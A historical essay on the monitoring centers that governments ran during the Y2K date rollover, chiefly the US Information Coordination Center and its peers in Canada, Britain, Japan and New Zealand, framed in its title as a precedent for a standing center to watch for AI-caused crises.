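# Y2K rollover monitoring centers and what a standing equivalent for AI crises would need

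## Why governments set up centers to watch the date change

Governments and industries used temporary Y2K monitoring centers to track whether electricity, telephones, banks and other computer-dependent services were still working around midnight on 31 December 1999. Staff collected reports, summarized them and shared them with other agencies, industries and countries. The main U.S. center was the Information Coordination Center (ICC) in Washington. A smaller body, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC), linked the officials leading Y2K work in each country. Together they are a precedent for a permanent center that would watch for crises caused by AI systems.

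### The two-digit year

The Y2K problem was a fault in software and devices that stored the year as two digits. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s dropped the "19" because computer memory was very expensive, and they assumed that owners would replace the equipment long before 2000. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes how old systems instead survived under layers of updates. Newer programs had to exchange data with them, so two-digit years stayed in use for decades after memory stopped being scarce.

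GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, gives the example of someone born in 1925, who turns 75 in 2000. A program that stores full years subtracts 1925 from 2000 and gets 75, but one that stores only the last two digits subtracts 25 from 00 and gets minus 25. The second program therefore treats the beneficiary as not yet born and stops a pension that he or she already draws.

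A fault of this kind could crash a computer or make it print obvious nonsense. The Senate committee warned that it could also produce wrong data that nobody noticed until much later. This was a problem for anyone planning to monitor the date change, because people can report only what they have noticed.

Officials feared trouble in many sectors at once because programmers everywhere had taken the same shortcut, and the date change would expose it everywhere within a day. Engineers call this correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 13073* (1998) directed federal agencies to work with the private operators of critical systems, including those in banking and finance, telecommunications, public health, transportation and electric power. These sectors also depend on one another, since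 even a bank with perfect software needs power and a telephone line.

Repairs reduced the risk of Y2K failures but did not eliminate it. In May 1997, only 21 percent of the federal government's 6,000 or so most important systems were ready. By mid-December 1999, agencies had finished 6,167 of 6,175, according to *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), a report by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The report put the federal cost at $8.38 billion over five fiscal years. OMB still expected some failures. Programmers could have missed errors in the millions of lines they had rewritten or overlooked chips embedded in equipment, and an agency's suppliers, contractors or state partners could fail even if the agency did not. The Social Security Administration had already found errors in repaired software. By July 1999, it had run a checking tool on about 92 percent of its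 compatible repaired applications, and GAO counted more than 1,500 date errors in the results.

Somebody therefore had to watch the rollover, the passage from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. It would take many hours, because each time zone reached midnight separately and systems that kept Greenwich Mean Time changed date at midnight GMT, whatever the local time. For Washington, it would begin at 6 a.m. on New Year's Eve, when New Zealand entered 2000. The danger would also last beyond the next morning. In testimony that the State Department printed as International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999), the official in charge of the US effort called it a myth that anyone could consider the matter finished on New Year's Day. Billing and financial cycles would reveal more faults for weeks, and a few agencies had already found minor ones in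 systems they had fixed and tested when the government's fiscal year 2000 began.

### Twenty-five sectors and fifteen emergency centers

That official was John Koskinen, who had been deputy director for management at OMB and had coordinated the agencies during the government shutdowns of 1995. Clinton's order of 4 February 1998 created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and Koskinen became its chair. The council had members from every executive department and from other agencies that the chair could choose. Clinton made the chair the government's chief spokesperson on Y2K at home and abroad and told him to coordinate with states, localities and tribes and to promote a suitable federal role toward private industry. In March 1998, Koskinen told House members that the public was owed an effort that went beyond federal systems, according to Government Executive (1998).

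His essay in Government Executive during the COVID-19 pandemic, *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, describes how the Council did this. The members spent an afternoon listing the areas outside the federal government where computer failures would seriously harm the country. They started with electricity, telecommunications, finance and transportation, and finished with a list of 25 that included water treatment, chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and state and local government. For each area, the Council formed a working group of the relevant agency and the industry's national associations. The Federal Reserve took finance, and the Energy Department took the utilities and oil and gas.

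The associations hesitated, and many told Koskinen that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but had never organized operations. Companies had a harder objection. Their lawyers warned that swapping Y2K information with competitors could bring antitrust charges, and that a company could be sued if its information turned out to be wrong. Koskinen asked Congress to limit that liability, and in 1998 it passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which also guaranteed confidentiality to companies that answered the Council's surveys. Koskinen credits the law with freeing the flow of information between companies. The working groups existed to speed up repairs, but they also left the Council with a known contact in each industry and some habit of candor, both of which a monitoring center would need.

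The government had no place to combine information from different organizations. It wanted what emergency managers call shared situational awareness, which means that several organizations have the same current picture of what is working, what has failed and what may fail next. A power company knows whether its own plants are running, but not whether the telephone exchanges two states away are down or whether the same control equipment failed in Asia ten hours earlier.

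The government already had roughly 15 emergency operations centers, in agencies ranging from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to the State Department. Koskinen argued for a new one because, as he told the journalist Christopher Dorobek in *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action*, none of them could collect and coordinate information on working systems from the whole federal government, states, localities, tribes, critical industries and foreign countries. He also argued that the important reports about a hurricane come from one location, while Y2K could cause problems anywhere. People who asked what was happening, he said in Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status* (1999), would mean "what's happening everywhere in the world at one time."

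Geography also affected relief. After a storm, undamaged regions can send crews and supplies to the damaged one. With many regions at risk of failing together, none could count on its neighbors, so Koskinen's Council advised states and localities to be ready to cope alone at first. Whoever held the few national reserves would have to know where they were needed most. FEMA had faced a similar problem while planning. In November 1998, Lacy Suitor, a senior FEMA official, said the agency could not prepare its emergency response plan until the Council supplied more assessments of who was ready (Route Fifty, *FEMA calls on president's council for more help on 2000 preparations*, 1998).

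Koskinen's argument was sound, but it supports less than it may seem to. His plan relied on the 15 centers to gather reports, and he did not claim they were bad at it. States would report to FEMA, embassies to the State Department, and power companies to the Energy Department, and each agency would send the results on. Combining the reports was the only new task, and in principle an existing office could have taken it on.

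The existing office most likely to take on the monitoring was the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), where 107 people at FBI headquarters gathered information on computer attacks and issued warnings to government and industry. But in *Year 2000 Technology Problem* (Vatis, 1999), its representative, Michael Vatis, told the Senate's Y2K committee that the NIPC was responsible for intentional threats, not software glitches or accidental failures. He added that in the first minutes of an outage, people might be unable to tell a date fault from an intrusion, so the NIPC and the new center, the ICC, would have to share what they learned. He planned to post someone from the NIPC at the ICC over the New Year. No office was responsible for watching for accidental failures across all sectors. Clinton could have filled that gap by ordering a wider mandate for the NIPC, but he ordered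 the creation of a separate center instead.

### From the UN meeting to the June order

International coordination came first. Koskinen visited the United Nations in the spring of 1998, and by the summer he had concluded that it would not take on the problem by itself. With the help of Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, he and his colleagues invited member countries to a meeting in the first week of December 1998. He hoped for about 30 countries, and by his recollection 100 came. A committee of 12 Y2K leaders from different countries divided the work by continent so that it would not look like a purely American venture. The meetings brought together the national Y2K coordinators, the officials who led each country's work and spoke for it abroad. They met again in June 1999 to compare notes and discuss contingency plans, with 170 countries taking part.

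Between the two meetings, the coordinators gained an office that would last until the date had passed, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC). The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion welcomed it in a press release of 5 February 1999. The IYCC worked under UN auspices with World Bank money, according to its final report (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). During the rollover, it would give countries a common place to post their status.

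In Washington, the Council announced on 23 April 1999 that Peter Kind, a retired Army lieutenant general who had directed the Army's information systems for command and control, would head the ICC. Clinton's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) provided the legal basis on 14 June, 200 days before the end of the year. It placed the center in the General Services Administration, the agency that runs federal buildings and purchasing. Kind had less than six months, by Dorobek's count, to obtain a budget, recruit staff and set up the flow of information.

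### Collecting, deciding and repairing

Journalists called the ICC a command center, a term that can cover three different jobs. Collecting status means finding out what works and what does not. Deciding means choosing a response, such as which city to send generators to. Repairing or relieving means getting the failed system running again, or supplying people until it runs. An emergency headquarters often does all three in one building, so readers could easily assume that the ICC did too.

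Koskinen told the Senate committee in July 1999 that the ICC would collect information but would not make decisions or help restore crashed computers, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K*. The center would analyze the reports, put them in context and send them to whichever agency would handle a response, as he repeated that autumn in Nextgov's *Center gives global view of Y2K problems* (1999). Those agencies would decide what to do, with help from the administration's emergency response teams. For repairs, industries could turn to their own associations and to the agency in charge of their sector. Where sectors overlapped, the National Security Council and the State Department would have teams ready. Vatis said the government had neither the staff nor the expertise to fix private systems, so their owners would have to do it, with federal help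 only where a failure threatened national or economic security.

Clinton's June order had given the ICC a broader role than the one Koskinen described to the Senate about six weeks later. Under the order, the ICC would coordinate the agencies' assessments of Y2K emergencies and, if necessary, assist them in "reconstitution", the official term for restoring failed systems. The order also called for ICC staff with expertise in recovery. The difference matters more for anyone copying the design than for what happened, because the legal text alone would suggest a center that helped with recovery. The narrower role also suited Koskinen's bargain with industry. He had persuaded the trade associations to cooperate by assuring them that the government had come to help and would not tell them what to do, and a center that issued orders would have strained that promise.

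### Senator Bennett's question

The sharpest doubt was about cost. Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, asked at a hearing on 29 July 1999 whether it was wise to spend $40 million to $50 million on a center the country would use so briefly. The plan then was to run it around the clock from 30 December, keep it fully active through the first two weeks of January, and retain a small core staff until June.

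The officials replied that the money would serve a purpose beyond Y2K. Koskinen said Y2K was not a one-time issue, because attackers would still threaten the same infrastructure afterward. He had been developing the ICC with Richard Clarke, the National Security Council's coordinator for infrastructure protection, and said the council would apply the ICC's lessons to a broader federal plan to protect the country's technology infrastructure. John Tritak, who directed the Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office, saw a "natural relationship" between the ICC and his office's work against cyberterrorism, and wanted the government to get as much as it could from the experience. Vatis told the same hearing that Y2K should serve as an exercise for the longer-term task of protecting infrastructure.

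This answer to Bennett was only half convincing. He had asked about a building, its equipment and a reporting network, but the officials spoke mostly of lessons, which an agency can keep after the building closes. In Government Executive's account of the hearing, none of them promised to keep the center open. They could have defended the ICC as insurance for the rollover alone, since even $50 million was about 0.6 percent of what federal agencies expected to spend on Y2K. Because they argued from its later use instead, Congress could judge the ICC by whether anyone found one. In February 2000, *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails* (Dorobek, 2000) reported that OMB was about to announce that the center would be dismantled and its equipment sent to FEMA.

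## How the US Information Coordination Center collected and passed on reports

Typically, a company told its trade association, or a town told its state, whether its services were working. The association or state entered the answer into a shared database, the Information Collection and Reporting System (ICRS). At the ICC, officials who covered the relevant sector read the entry, looked into anything that seemed serious and wrote a summary for John Koskinen. Federal agencies used the results to decide whether to act, and Koskinen used them to brief the public.

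### The room and its staff

The ICC occupied the upper floors of a former Secret Service building a few blocks from the White House. In August 1999, Dorobek found about 20 staff members there, with paper nameplates on their doors. When Koskinen showed reporters the main room that autumn, it held 98 workstations and nine flat television screens, according to Government Executive's *Federal Y2K center almost ready for prime time*. A glass-walled "war room" in the middle had 16 desks for Koskinen, center director Peter Kind and other senior officials. According to Route Fifty, the desks outside the glass were grouped into government, finance, energy and telecommunications, and each had a small camera for video calls.

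A core staff of about 30 ran the center, and federal agencies lent it more people for the rollover. *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) put the total at 175 to 200, including the contractors who supported the data systems. They worked in shifts, and Stone (1999), in *DoD Helps Governmentwide Preparations for Y2K Main Event*, expected about 100 people to fill the room, which roughly matches the number of workstations.

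By the autumn, the center's estimated cost had reached nearly $50 million. That is about $4.5 million for each of the 11 days on which the ICRS took scheduled reports, although some of the money bought equipment that FEMA could use afterward.

The center opened on 28 December, operating from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Its staff then worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000). ICRS reporting ended on 7 January, according to a GAO director's testimony that drew on his office's observations of the ICC (Willemssen, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, 2000). In July, Koskinen had planned to keep the center fully active for a week longer. For the rest of January, federal agencies sent a daily status report by e-mail. Kind's staff planned to return to full operation from 28 February to 1 March, in case programs failed to recognize 2000 as a leap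 year.

### From a power company to the energy desk

Reports on electric power had one of the clearest routes to the ICC. The Energy Department already had an emergency operations center, and MarineLink reported before the rollover that the department would staff it around the clock from 28 December. The deputy energy secretary told CBS News that private power companies nationwide would send information to that one center.

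Representatives of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body concerned with keeping the grid running, sat beside the department's own officials. NERC was a National Information Center, the ICC's term for a private body, usually a trade association, that reported for its industry. Three other National Information Centers, one for oil and two for natural gas, had representatives in the same room. Seating them together made sense because many power plants burn gas, so a gas failure could soon cause a power failure.

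If a utility had lost a generating plant shortly after midnight, it would have told NERC. NERC's representatives and Energy Department officials would have worked out what the loss meant for supply, and each side could then have filed its own entry in the ICRS. NERC reported on specific power organizations, while the department rated electric power as a whole, along with oil, gas, federal power, and its own computers and buildings. Other Energy officials, who ran the energy desk at the ICC, would have read both entries and sent a summary to Koskinen and Kind.

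Filing twice was useful because a lower rating for the whole sector could mean one large failure or many small ones, and readers could tell which from NERC's entries. Kind later described the ICRS as a near-real-time system that summarized the data but let users look at the detail.

Willemssen listed 11 National Information Centers in nine sectors, each paired with a federal lead:

| Federal lead | Sector | National Information Centers |
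|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Electric power | NERC |
| Energy Department | Oil | American Petroleum Institute |
| Energy Department | Natural gas | American Gas Association; Interstate Natural Gas Association of America |
| Health and Human Services Department | Pharmaceuticals | National Association of Chain Drug Stores; National Pharmaceutical Alliance |
| Transportation Department | Airlines | Air Transport Association |
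| Securities and Exchange Commission | Finance | Securities Industry Association |
| National Communications System | Telecommunications | Network Reliability and Interoperability Council |
| ICC | Retail | National Retail Federation |
| ICC | Cyber assurance | Cyber Assurance National Information Center |

Many of the industries with National Information Centers had never run one before, Koskinen told the House in November testimony printed by International Information Programs. Other industries had no center. The ICC divided its work into 24 sectors, and the Environmental Protection Agency covered drinking water, wastewater and chemical manufacturing. None of these three had a National Information Center, so the EPA's desk officers had to rely on their agency's contacts, the news and whatever states and localities entered.

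Telecommunications companies worried instead that reporting would give information to their competitors. Their reports went to the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications (NCC), an office where government and industry staff worked together. The NCC built its own database, and its staff were ready to process reports from 82 national and international companies (Barrett, 2000, *Y2K Bug Doesn't Infect NS/EP Telecommunications*). Companies could report anonymously, and groups of companies could agree in advance which items they would share. More than 90 command centers filed reports, with about 20 reports on the first day and nearly 260 over New Year's Eve and New Year's Day. Anonymity makes it easier to be candid, but if the staff who receive a report don't know who sent it, they can't phone for details.

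The NCC's manager, Bernie Farrell, was confident about the telephone networks because companies had tested them together. He was less sure about the services the networks relied on, and he wondered whether a power failure could cause a telecommunications outage. He could not tell from his own database, which held reports from telephone companies. The NCC placed staff at the ICC and at FEMA headquarters, where they could hear about the power grid from the people monitoring it.

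National Information Centers also passed reports between companies. The Cyber Assurance center, which the nonprofit engineering company Mitre ran with volunteers from industry, planned to put the administrators of failing systems directly in touch with security vendors. An association of internet providers would keep a telephone conference open from 6 a.m. on New Year's Eve and share "trouble tickets", or records of individual faults, on the web. According to Computerworld's *Internet Y2K monitoring plans outlined*, if a system failed in New Zealand, anyone farther west with the same equipment and configuration could start on a fix before midnight reached them. The technical detail in the tickets was more useful for this than a color rating.

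### Green, yellow and red

An ICC contractor built the ICRS, with a set of input screens for each kind of organization. The person filing a report chose green for normal service, yellow for reduced capacity, capability or service, or red for a significant reduction. The ICC told every organization to file twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and whenever its status changed significantly. That comes to 22 scheduled reports from each organization.

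The Senate committee called this "exception-based" reporting. A sector counted as green until its reporter described an incident that might affect it. This spared a utility from listing the thousands of machines that were running properly and let a desk officer in Washington look for the few yellow or red entries.

With exception-based reporting, a state that has lost its telephones may be unable to report the failure, and its silence can be mistaken for a sign that all is well. The twice-daily deadline reduced this risk. If everyone had to confirm a green rating each morning and evening, a missing report was a reason to call.

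Organizations also had to report incidents whether or not Y2K had caused them, so nobody had to diagnose a fault before reporting it. This avoided the early confusion between date faults and intrusions that Michael Vatis had warned about. But the reports would also include ordinary breakdowns. Koskinen pointed out to reporters that some computer is always failing somewhere, so he wanted organizations to call themselves normal if they were operating within defined limits. In the autumn of 1999, the ICC was still defining "normal". Nextgov reported that the center was also developing a baseline of normal computer performance so that its staff could separate ordinary faults from those that Y2K might have caused.

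Each organization judged for itself which color applied, so two states with similar outages could choose different ratings. The number of yellow entries would therefore have been a poor measure of how much had gone wrong. A rating was more useful as a prompt for the desk officer to find out more.

The colors described the state of services, so a bank that found a date error and fixed it before opening stayed green. Kind encouraged organizations to describe such faults in a remarks field. He told the GAO that the results were "mixed", because some organizations sent many details about minor anomalies and others sent nothing. An empty field could mean that nothing had failed or that the organization had left a fault out, and the ICC could not force private companies to report every fault.

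### Towns, states and FEMA

State and local reports came through FEMA, which already worked with the states during storms and floods. Each state named a contact to file its ICRS reports and chose how to collect reports from its towns and counties. It could use its existing reporting system or give local officials passwords to enter their status directly. Nextgov's *Y2K lesson* (2000) reported that Kind's staff had trained more than 400 people in 56 states and territories. According to the ICC, localities in 37 of them, about 750 in all, filed directly on or after 1 January. In the other 19, local reports could reach Washington only through the state's or territory's own reporting system.

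State officials reviewed the local entries and rated the state as a whole. They also filed a separate report on federally funded programs run by the states, such as food stamps and unemployment insurance. A state could have electricity and working telephones on Monday morning and still be unable to pay benefits, so an overall rating alone might have hidden the kind of failure that Y2K was most likely to cause.

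FEMA's ten regional centers checked the states' reports. When a state missed a report, the regional center contacted it and found out its status. The regional staff then filed a report for their region and joined a daily conference call with FEMA headquarters, which summarized the national position. On request, they also sent someone to a state's emergency center to help the state ask for federal aid. FEMA used about 800 employees for the rollover, including a few assigned to the ICC, which had roughly a quarter as many people.

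The regional centers had these duties only until 4 January, three days before ICRS reporting ended. Monday, 3 January, was the first business day of the year, and many offices ran their ordinary programs with the new date for the first time that week. The centers therefore stopped checking for missing reports while billing and benefit systems were still getting their first real use of the year.

A local report could pass through a state, a region and FEMA headquarters before it became part of the national summary. Each review could catch mistakes, but it could also take time. The states, FEMA and the ICC had also developed software that would let them all see the same national picture at once, so an official in Washington could check on one state without waiting for the summary.

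### Embassies and the military

Of the 24 major federal departments and agencies, 22 reported through the ICRS. The Defense Department could not report its status in an unclassified database, because a list of failing military systems would have helped an enemy. It instead sent classified reports over a secure line to a protected room at the ICC, the kind the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence.

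The State Department briefed the ICC verbally and, in the same protected room, gave it access to Weathervane, a system containing each embassy's assessment of conditions in its host country. Koskinen described Weathervane as a user's report. Embassy staff could say whether the power and telephones were working where they were, but unlike officials in the United States, they could not check with all the private companies that provided those services.

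Because of these arrangements, the ICRS did not contain everything the ICC knew. Anyone who wanted all of it had to combine the database with the classified material, and be careful about repeating that material outside the protected room. Commerce, Defense and State officials shared the desk for national security and international affairs, which would have handled much of this work.

The ICC also received reports on other countries from the Transportation Department, the National Security Council and the National Information Centers. Another source was Global Status Watch, the IYCC's website, where national coordinators posted their countries' status in a form much like that of the ICRS.

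### From the sector desk to the reader

Each of the ICC's 24 sectors had at least one lead agency. The Agriculture Department, for example, led on food and the Social Security Administration on federal benefits. Vatis's organization, the National Infrastructure Protection Center, had the place he had wanted for it at the ICC, as part of the cyber-assurance desk.

Besides reading the database, desk officers telephoned and e-mailed their own agencies, followed the news, and pursued anything that looked both significant and relevant to Y2K. When small businesses began having problems, officials from the Small Business Administration got the details from their agency's regional offices. Another desk officer, from the health department, saw an Internet report of a faulty hospital dispensing system and asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate. Someone from outside the department might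 not have known whom to ask. The FDA found that the report was false.

Koskinen relied on these desks because he had to explain events to the public. Each sector gave him periodic summaries, and he held regular press briefings from the ICC in the week before and the week after the rollover. The center also published status reports on its website, which had more than 3 million hits on 31 December.

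Agencies could get the underlying data faster. Kind had asked them in advance what they needed, and he designed the system to send it automatically once someone had entered a report and it had met the approval requirement. He wanted to avoid the delay of having the center study each report before forwarding it, and told Dorobek that the data would not travel "serially through the ICC and then out." Agencies could therefore act on an individual report before the ICC had finished its summary, at the risk of acting before a desk officer had checked it.

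Koskinen promised the regularly updated national and international reports to every federal agency and to every organization that shared information with the center. This gave trade associations a practical reason to take part, since in return for telling the ICC about their own industry, they would learn about the other industries their members depended on.

Agency officials at the ICC also passed on information. Randy Lovdahl, the Navy commander who represented the Defense Department, helped collect reports from several organizations, including the Interior Department and the American Red Cross, and watched for anything that might affect military operations. He told Stone that if power failures were spreading near an American base overseas, he could warn the Pentagon office monitoring defense infrastructure. An official in the room can recognize a problem that an automatic feed would miss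 because the agency hadn't thought to request it.

### Backup lines and the December exercise

The ICC was watching for failures in the same power and telephone networks that organizations depended on to send it reports. Most reports were to come in over the web. If that failed, organizations could use fax machines, mobile phones or dedicated telephone lines, with FEMA's emergency network as a last resort. Kind would not give journalists technical details of the center's systems because he was concerned about espionage.

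The National Communications System, the federal body to which the NCC belonged, issued more than 7,650 cards that gave officials priority on the public telephone network, because crowded lines on New Year's Eve could have blocked emergency calls even if every computer worked. It also ran a shortwave radio network called SHARES, in which 312 stations from 36 federal, state and industry organizations took part. Over nine days, radio operators filed 1,155 reports that their stations were available.

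No major failure required this backup. The NCC's own database went down for five minutes on 3 January because of a conflict while staff were copying data to tape. The outage was unrelated to the date change, but it shows why a monitoring center needs a second way to receive reports even when the feared failure does not happen.

Preparing people was harder than preparing equipment. Law enforcement, military and intelligence agencies were used to reporting incidents as they happened, but the Senate committee noted that most of the other organizations that reported to the ICC were not. Some found it hard to build a network for reporting this way. Kind tried to make reporting easier with standard templates and a list of questions prepared in advance.

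The ICC ran into problems when it tested its system, which was meant to pass on news quickly. It held a limited training exercise around 9 September 1999, a date that some programmers feared because old software could read a string of nines as a special code. By November, it had run one internal test and another with agencies. Koskinen acknowledged problems with how information was routed, and some agency officials said that filing a report took longer than they had expected.

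A full stress test followed in December. Koskinen had scheduled it for the first week of the month, about three weeks before the first live reports were due. The Senate committee recorded that the ICRS had problems in the test. It blamed nobody in particular but mentioned that work on organizing the center had started late.

The system worked better during the rollover than in the December exercise, which had not gone well. Willemssen concluded that ICRS reporting "generally worked as expected", and the Senate committee judged that the ICC had accomplished its mission. But there were few serious incidents that weekend, so the exercise may be better evidence of how the system would have behaved under strain.

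### A center that made no decisions

Koskinen had told Congress that the ICC would not make decisions or repair anything. Lovdahl explained, from an agency's perspective, that departments were expected to solve their problems "at the lowest possible level", as they normally would, while the ICC monitored the overall situation.

Under the rule, an organization could lower its rating to yellow without handing control of the problem to Washington, so it had less reason to hide the problem. The ICC needed people who could understand a report about a power plant, but not engineers who could restart one. Kind could send data to many agencies at once because none of them had to wait for the ICC's instructions. The agency that normally dealt with an industry remained in charge of the federal response, so responsibility was clear.

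Many of the people working at the ICC were senior officials who made decisions in their regular jobs. Clinton's order had called for agency heads to choose staff with expertise in "important management and technical areas". The Senate committee considered their presence one of the ICC's strengths, arguing that having command-level officials on the spot could have sped up communication if a major crisis had developed. For example, an official who learned at the energy desk that a region had lost power could have called their own department and been taken seriously at once.

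Stone reported that in an emergency, officials could form a catastrophic disaster response group. FEMA would lead it, as it did after hurricanes. The group would have had authority that the ICC lacked, and it could have used the ICC's information instead of working out separately what had failed.

The ban on decisions applied to the center, but officials working there kept the powers they had from their own agencies. This was a reasonable compromise, and no crisis was serious enough to test it. In a fast-moving crisis, though, officials in the same room could have begun to settle matters among themselves, and an agency or company outside might not have known whether it was receiving information or an order.

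It also depended on knowing the dates in advance, which let agencies spare senior people and train them for months beforehand. By mid-December, Lovdahl knew he would spend New Year's Eve on the ICC's night shift.

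## National and industry monitoring centers outside Washington

Other governments also had to decide whether the same people should watch for failures and deal with them. Canada gave much of both jobs to its armed forces. Britain and New Zealand set up civilian centers that, like the ICC, mainly collected and published information. Japan required institutions to report even minor faults. Some industries also exchanged reports across borders, because a company abroad with the same equipment could give a more useful warning than a national center.

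### Canada's military headquarters

In October 1998, Canada's prime minister appointed a coordinator for Y2K contingency planning, and the Department of National Defence created a National Planning Group for the coordinator to run. The group had to judge the risk to utilities, transportation, communications and government services. A House of Commons committee that examined the plans in 1999 found that the group relied completely on companies and public bodies to cooperate. The group apparently had no power to make anyone report, even though it was part of the defense department.

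Operation Abacus was the military part of the plan. The Department of National Defence (1999) described it as a way for the Canadian Forces to respond to requests for help. Maclean's reported in *Millennium Preparations* (1999) that it involved 1,200 military personnel, with a command post in Ottawa and five regional centers. About 500 troops and a few air force and navy advisers would work at an Ottawa training center for civil servants that had its own dormitories. Some would follow the weather while others kept in touch with the regional centers. They would mark problems across the country on a 15-by-10-foot map.

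The 1,200 figure appears to cover only the staff of these six centers, since Maclean's mentions the troops on standby separately. The Commons committee gave no total for the troops, but it recorded that regional military headquarters would control the operation and could draw on deployable people, equipment and supplies. Ottawa would therefore monitor the situation nationally, while regional commanders would have the resources to respond.

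Once someone marked the map, headquarters could get soldiers ready, but they would set out only if somebody asked for them. If a town lost power on New Year's Day, its own emergency services would respond first, as local services did in 90 percent of incidents. If they could not cope, the town could turn to its province, and the province to the federal government, with the military as the last resort. The committee heard that many mayors did not know what help the military could give, and it recommended keeping local officials informed as the date approached.

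Canada's advantage over the ICC was that the people following a failure belonged to the same organization as the soldiers who would respond to a request for help. The ICC would have had to rely on another agency to send anyone. Canada's approach took a much larger staff, six or seven times the ICC's if the 1,200 counts only the headquarters. The defense department had made Abacus its top priority from August 1998, and its officers expected to stay at their posts until the government gave the all clear, probably at the end of January. They had a recent reason to prepare for a hard winter, because the military had helped eastern Ontario and southern Quebec after the ice storm of 1998.

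### Britain's center in the Cabinet Office

Margaret Beckett, the minister primarily responsible for the British center, told the House of Commons on 15 December 1999 that it would operate from 31 December to 7 January and that more than 200 people would take part (Hansard, 1999). Most of its staff came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, and from the departments themselves. Others came from Action 2000, a company the government had set up to promote Y2K readiness.

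Each department would report significant problems in the sectors it made policy for. The center also had links with similar centers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and with the government's regional offices in England. Beckett promised that the center would give ministers and the media "up-to-the minute briefing", but her statement set no reporting schedule like the ICC's twice-daily rule. InternetNews' *UK Government Launches Bug-Tracking Site* reported that the center would work around the clock.

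Journalists would work inside the center, and Beckett told the House that the government would not control them. The public could learn quickly what officials knew, but officials would have less time to check an alarming report before journalists broadcast it. Beckett thought bad weather or the size of the celebrations could disrupt services as much as the Y2K problem, so the center also monitored those risks and took some of its staff from the culture department's millennium unit.

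The center was not responsible for repairs. The National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999), a report by Britain's public spending auditors, placed primary responsibility for action on individuals, companies, departments, regulators and other public bodies. But several ministers would be available to the center and every department would have someone on standby, so a minister who learned of a serious failure there could have spoken to the right department at once. Senior officials at the ICC were in a similar position, but the London arrangement included elected ministers.

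Britain tested its arrangements in Exercise Herald on 26 October, before the United States, whose ICC held its full stress test in December. Beckett judged that the exercise showed the arrangements were sound, and officials then had two months to make improvements.

Monitoring continued more slowly after the center closed. Departments filled in questionnaires about how the date change had affected their own systems, and Beckett published the results in late February (Hansard, 2000). A questionnaire is no help in an emergency, but it can pick up faults that nobody noticed in the first week. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports only a handful of minor failures across government, all of which departments had fixed quickly.

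### Japan's duty to report

Japan asked for much more than the British, who asked departments for significant problems. On 4 January, its national Y2K coordinator, Kaoru Ishikawa, told his foreign counterparts that institutions in even the most remote regions had been obliged to report any glitch that could be related to Y2K. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000) also records the reply of Bruce McConnell, the IYCC's director, who thought that most other governments had probably collected only serious faults and that Japan might have had the most comprehensive system.

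The faults that became public were often small. The electricity company TEPCO disclosed a problem with a meeting-room booking program, according to Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* (2000). Under the ICC's color ratings, a plant with that fault would have stayed green, and the ICC might never have heard about it. Reports of small faults can still be worth collecting, because the same software may do a more important job somewhere else.

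A low threshold also brings in reports before anyone knows the cause. Shortly after midnight, local government stations stopped receiving data from radiation monitors around the Shika nuclear plant. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Status of the Ishikawa Prefecture Monitoring System* (2000), posted at 11:01 that morning, reported that the monitors were still measuring radiation but could not transmit the results, and that the reactor was unaffected. Officials had not confirmed that the date change was responsible, so readers abroad could not tell from the notice whether to look for the same fault at home.

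Ishikawa described a duty to report rather than a power to direct repairs. The potentially most serious of these faults occurred at TEPCO's Fukushima Number 2 plant, where engineers traced it to a single clock within a few hours.

### New Zealand's first reports

In New Zealand, the Ministry of Emergency Management collected reports, and the Y2K Readiness Commission evaluated them and explained them to the public. Both worked in and around the Beehive, the government building in Wellington. A journalist who was there recalled about 100 people in its basement bunker and a nearby banquet hall, about half of them from the commission, according to Scoop. The total was more than half the number of people who worked at the ICC, although New Zealand has only about a tenth of California's population.

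Emergency services and utilities around the country reported to the ministry's National Incident Monitoring Center. *New Zealand OK in Y2K* (1999) describes how the fax machines stood in one room while staff in another checked the reports and entered the data. "Interpreters" then worked out what the data meant. At the ICC, a desk officer usually did both the checking and the interpreting for a sector. The first fault reported by fax was a broken pump at the water supply of Morrinsville, a small town. The pump had failed just before midnight, probably because of the wind, and someone had already repaired it.

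The ministry's chief executive said publicly at 12:05 a.m. that utilities and the power grid appeared to be holding up, and the head of the commission spoke five minutes later, the New Zealand Herald reported. The commission held briefings at 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. At the second, it reported no Y2K interruptions in any of the 12 sectors it was monitoring, according to Computerworld's *All well says Y2K commission*. It also sent its reports to the IYCC.

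A statement five minutes after midnight could show that the power was on, but not that next week's bills would be right. It was still useful to countries that had not reached midnight, since they most feared losing electricity and telephones.

Scoop's *The Facts*, published before the rollover, said the New Zealand government aimed to make the information available to those who had to make decisions. By that description, the center's role was to inform, although it sat inside the ministry responsible for emergencies. New Zealand did not repeat the effort for 29 February. John Good, the commission's technical adviser, told Adam Gifford of the New Zealand Herald that each sector would watch its own systems on leap day. The government had paid for the New Year watch because it feared for the control systems in essential services and worried that the public might panic, but both fears had eased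 by February.

### The same equipment in another country

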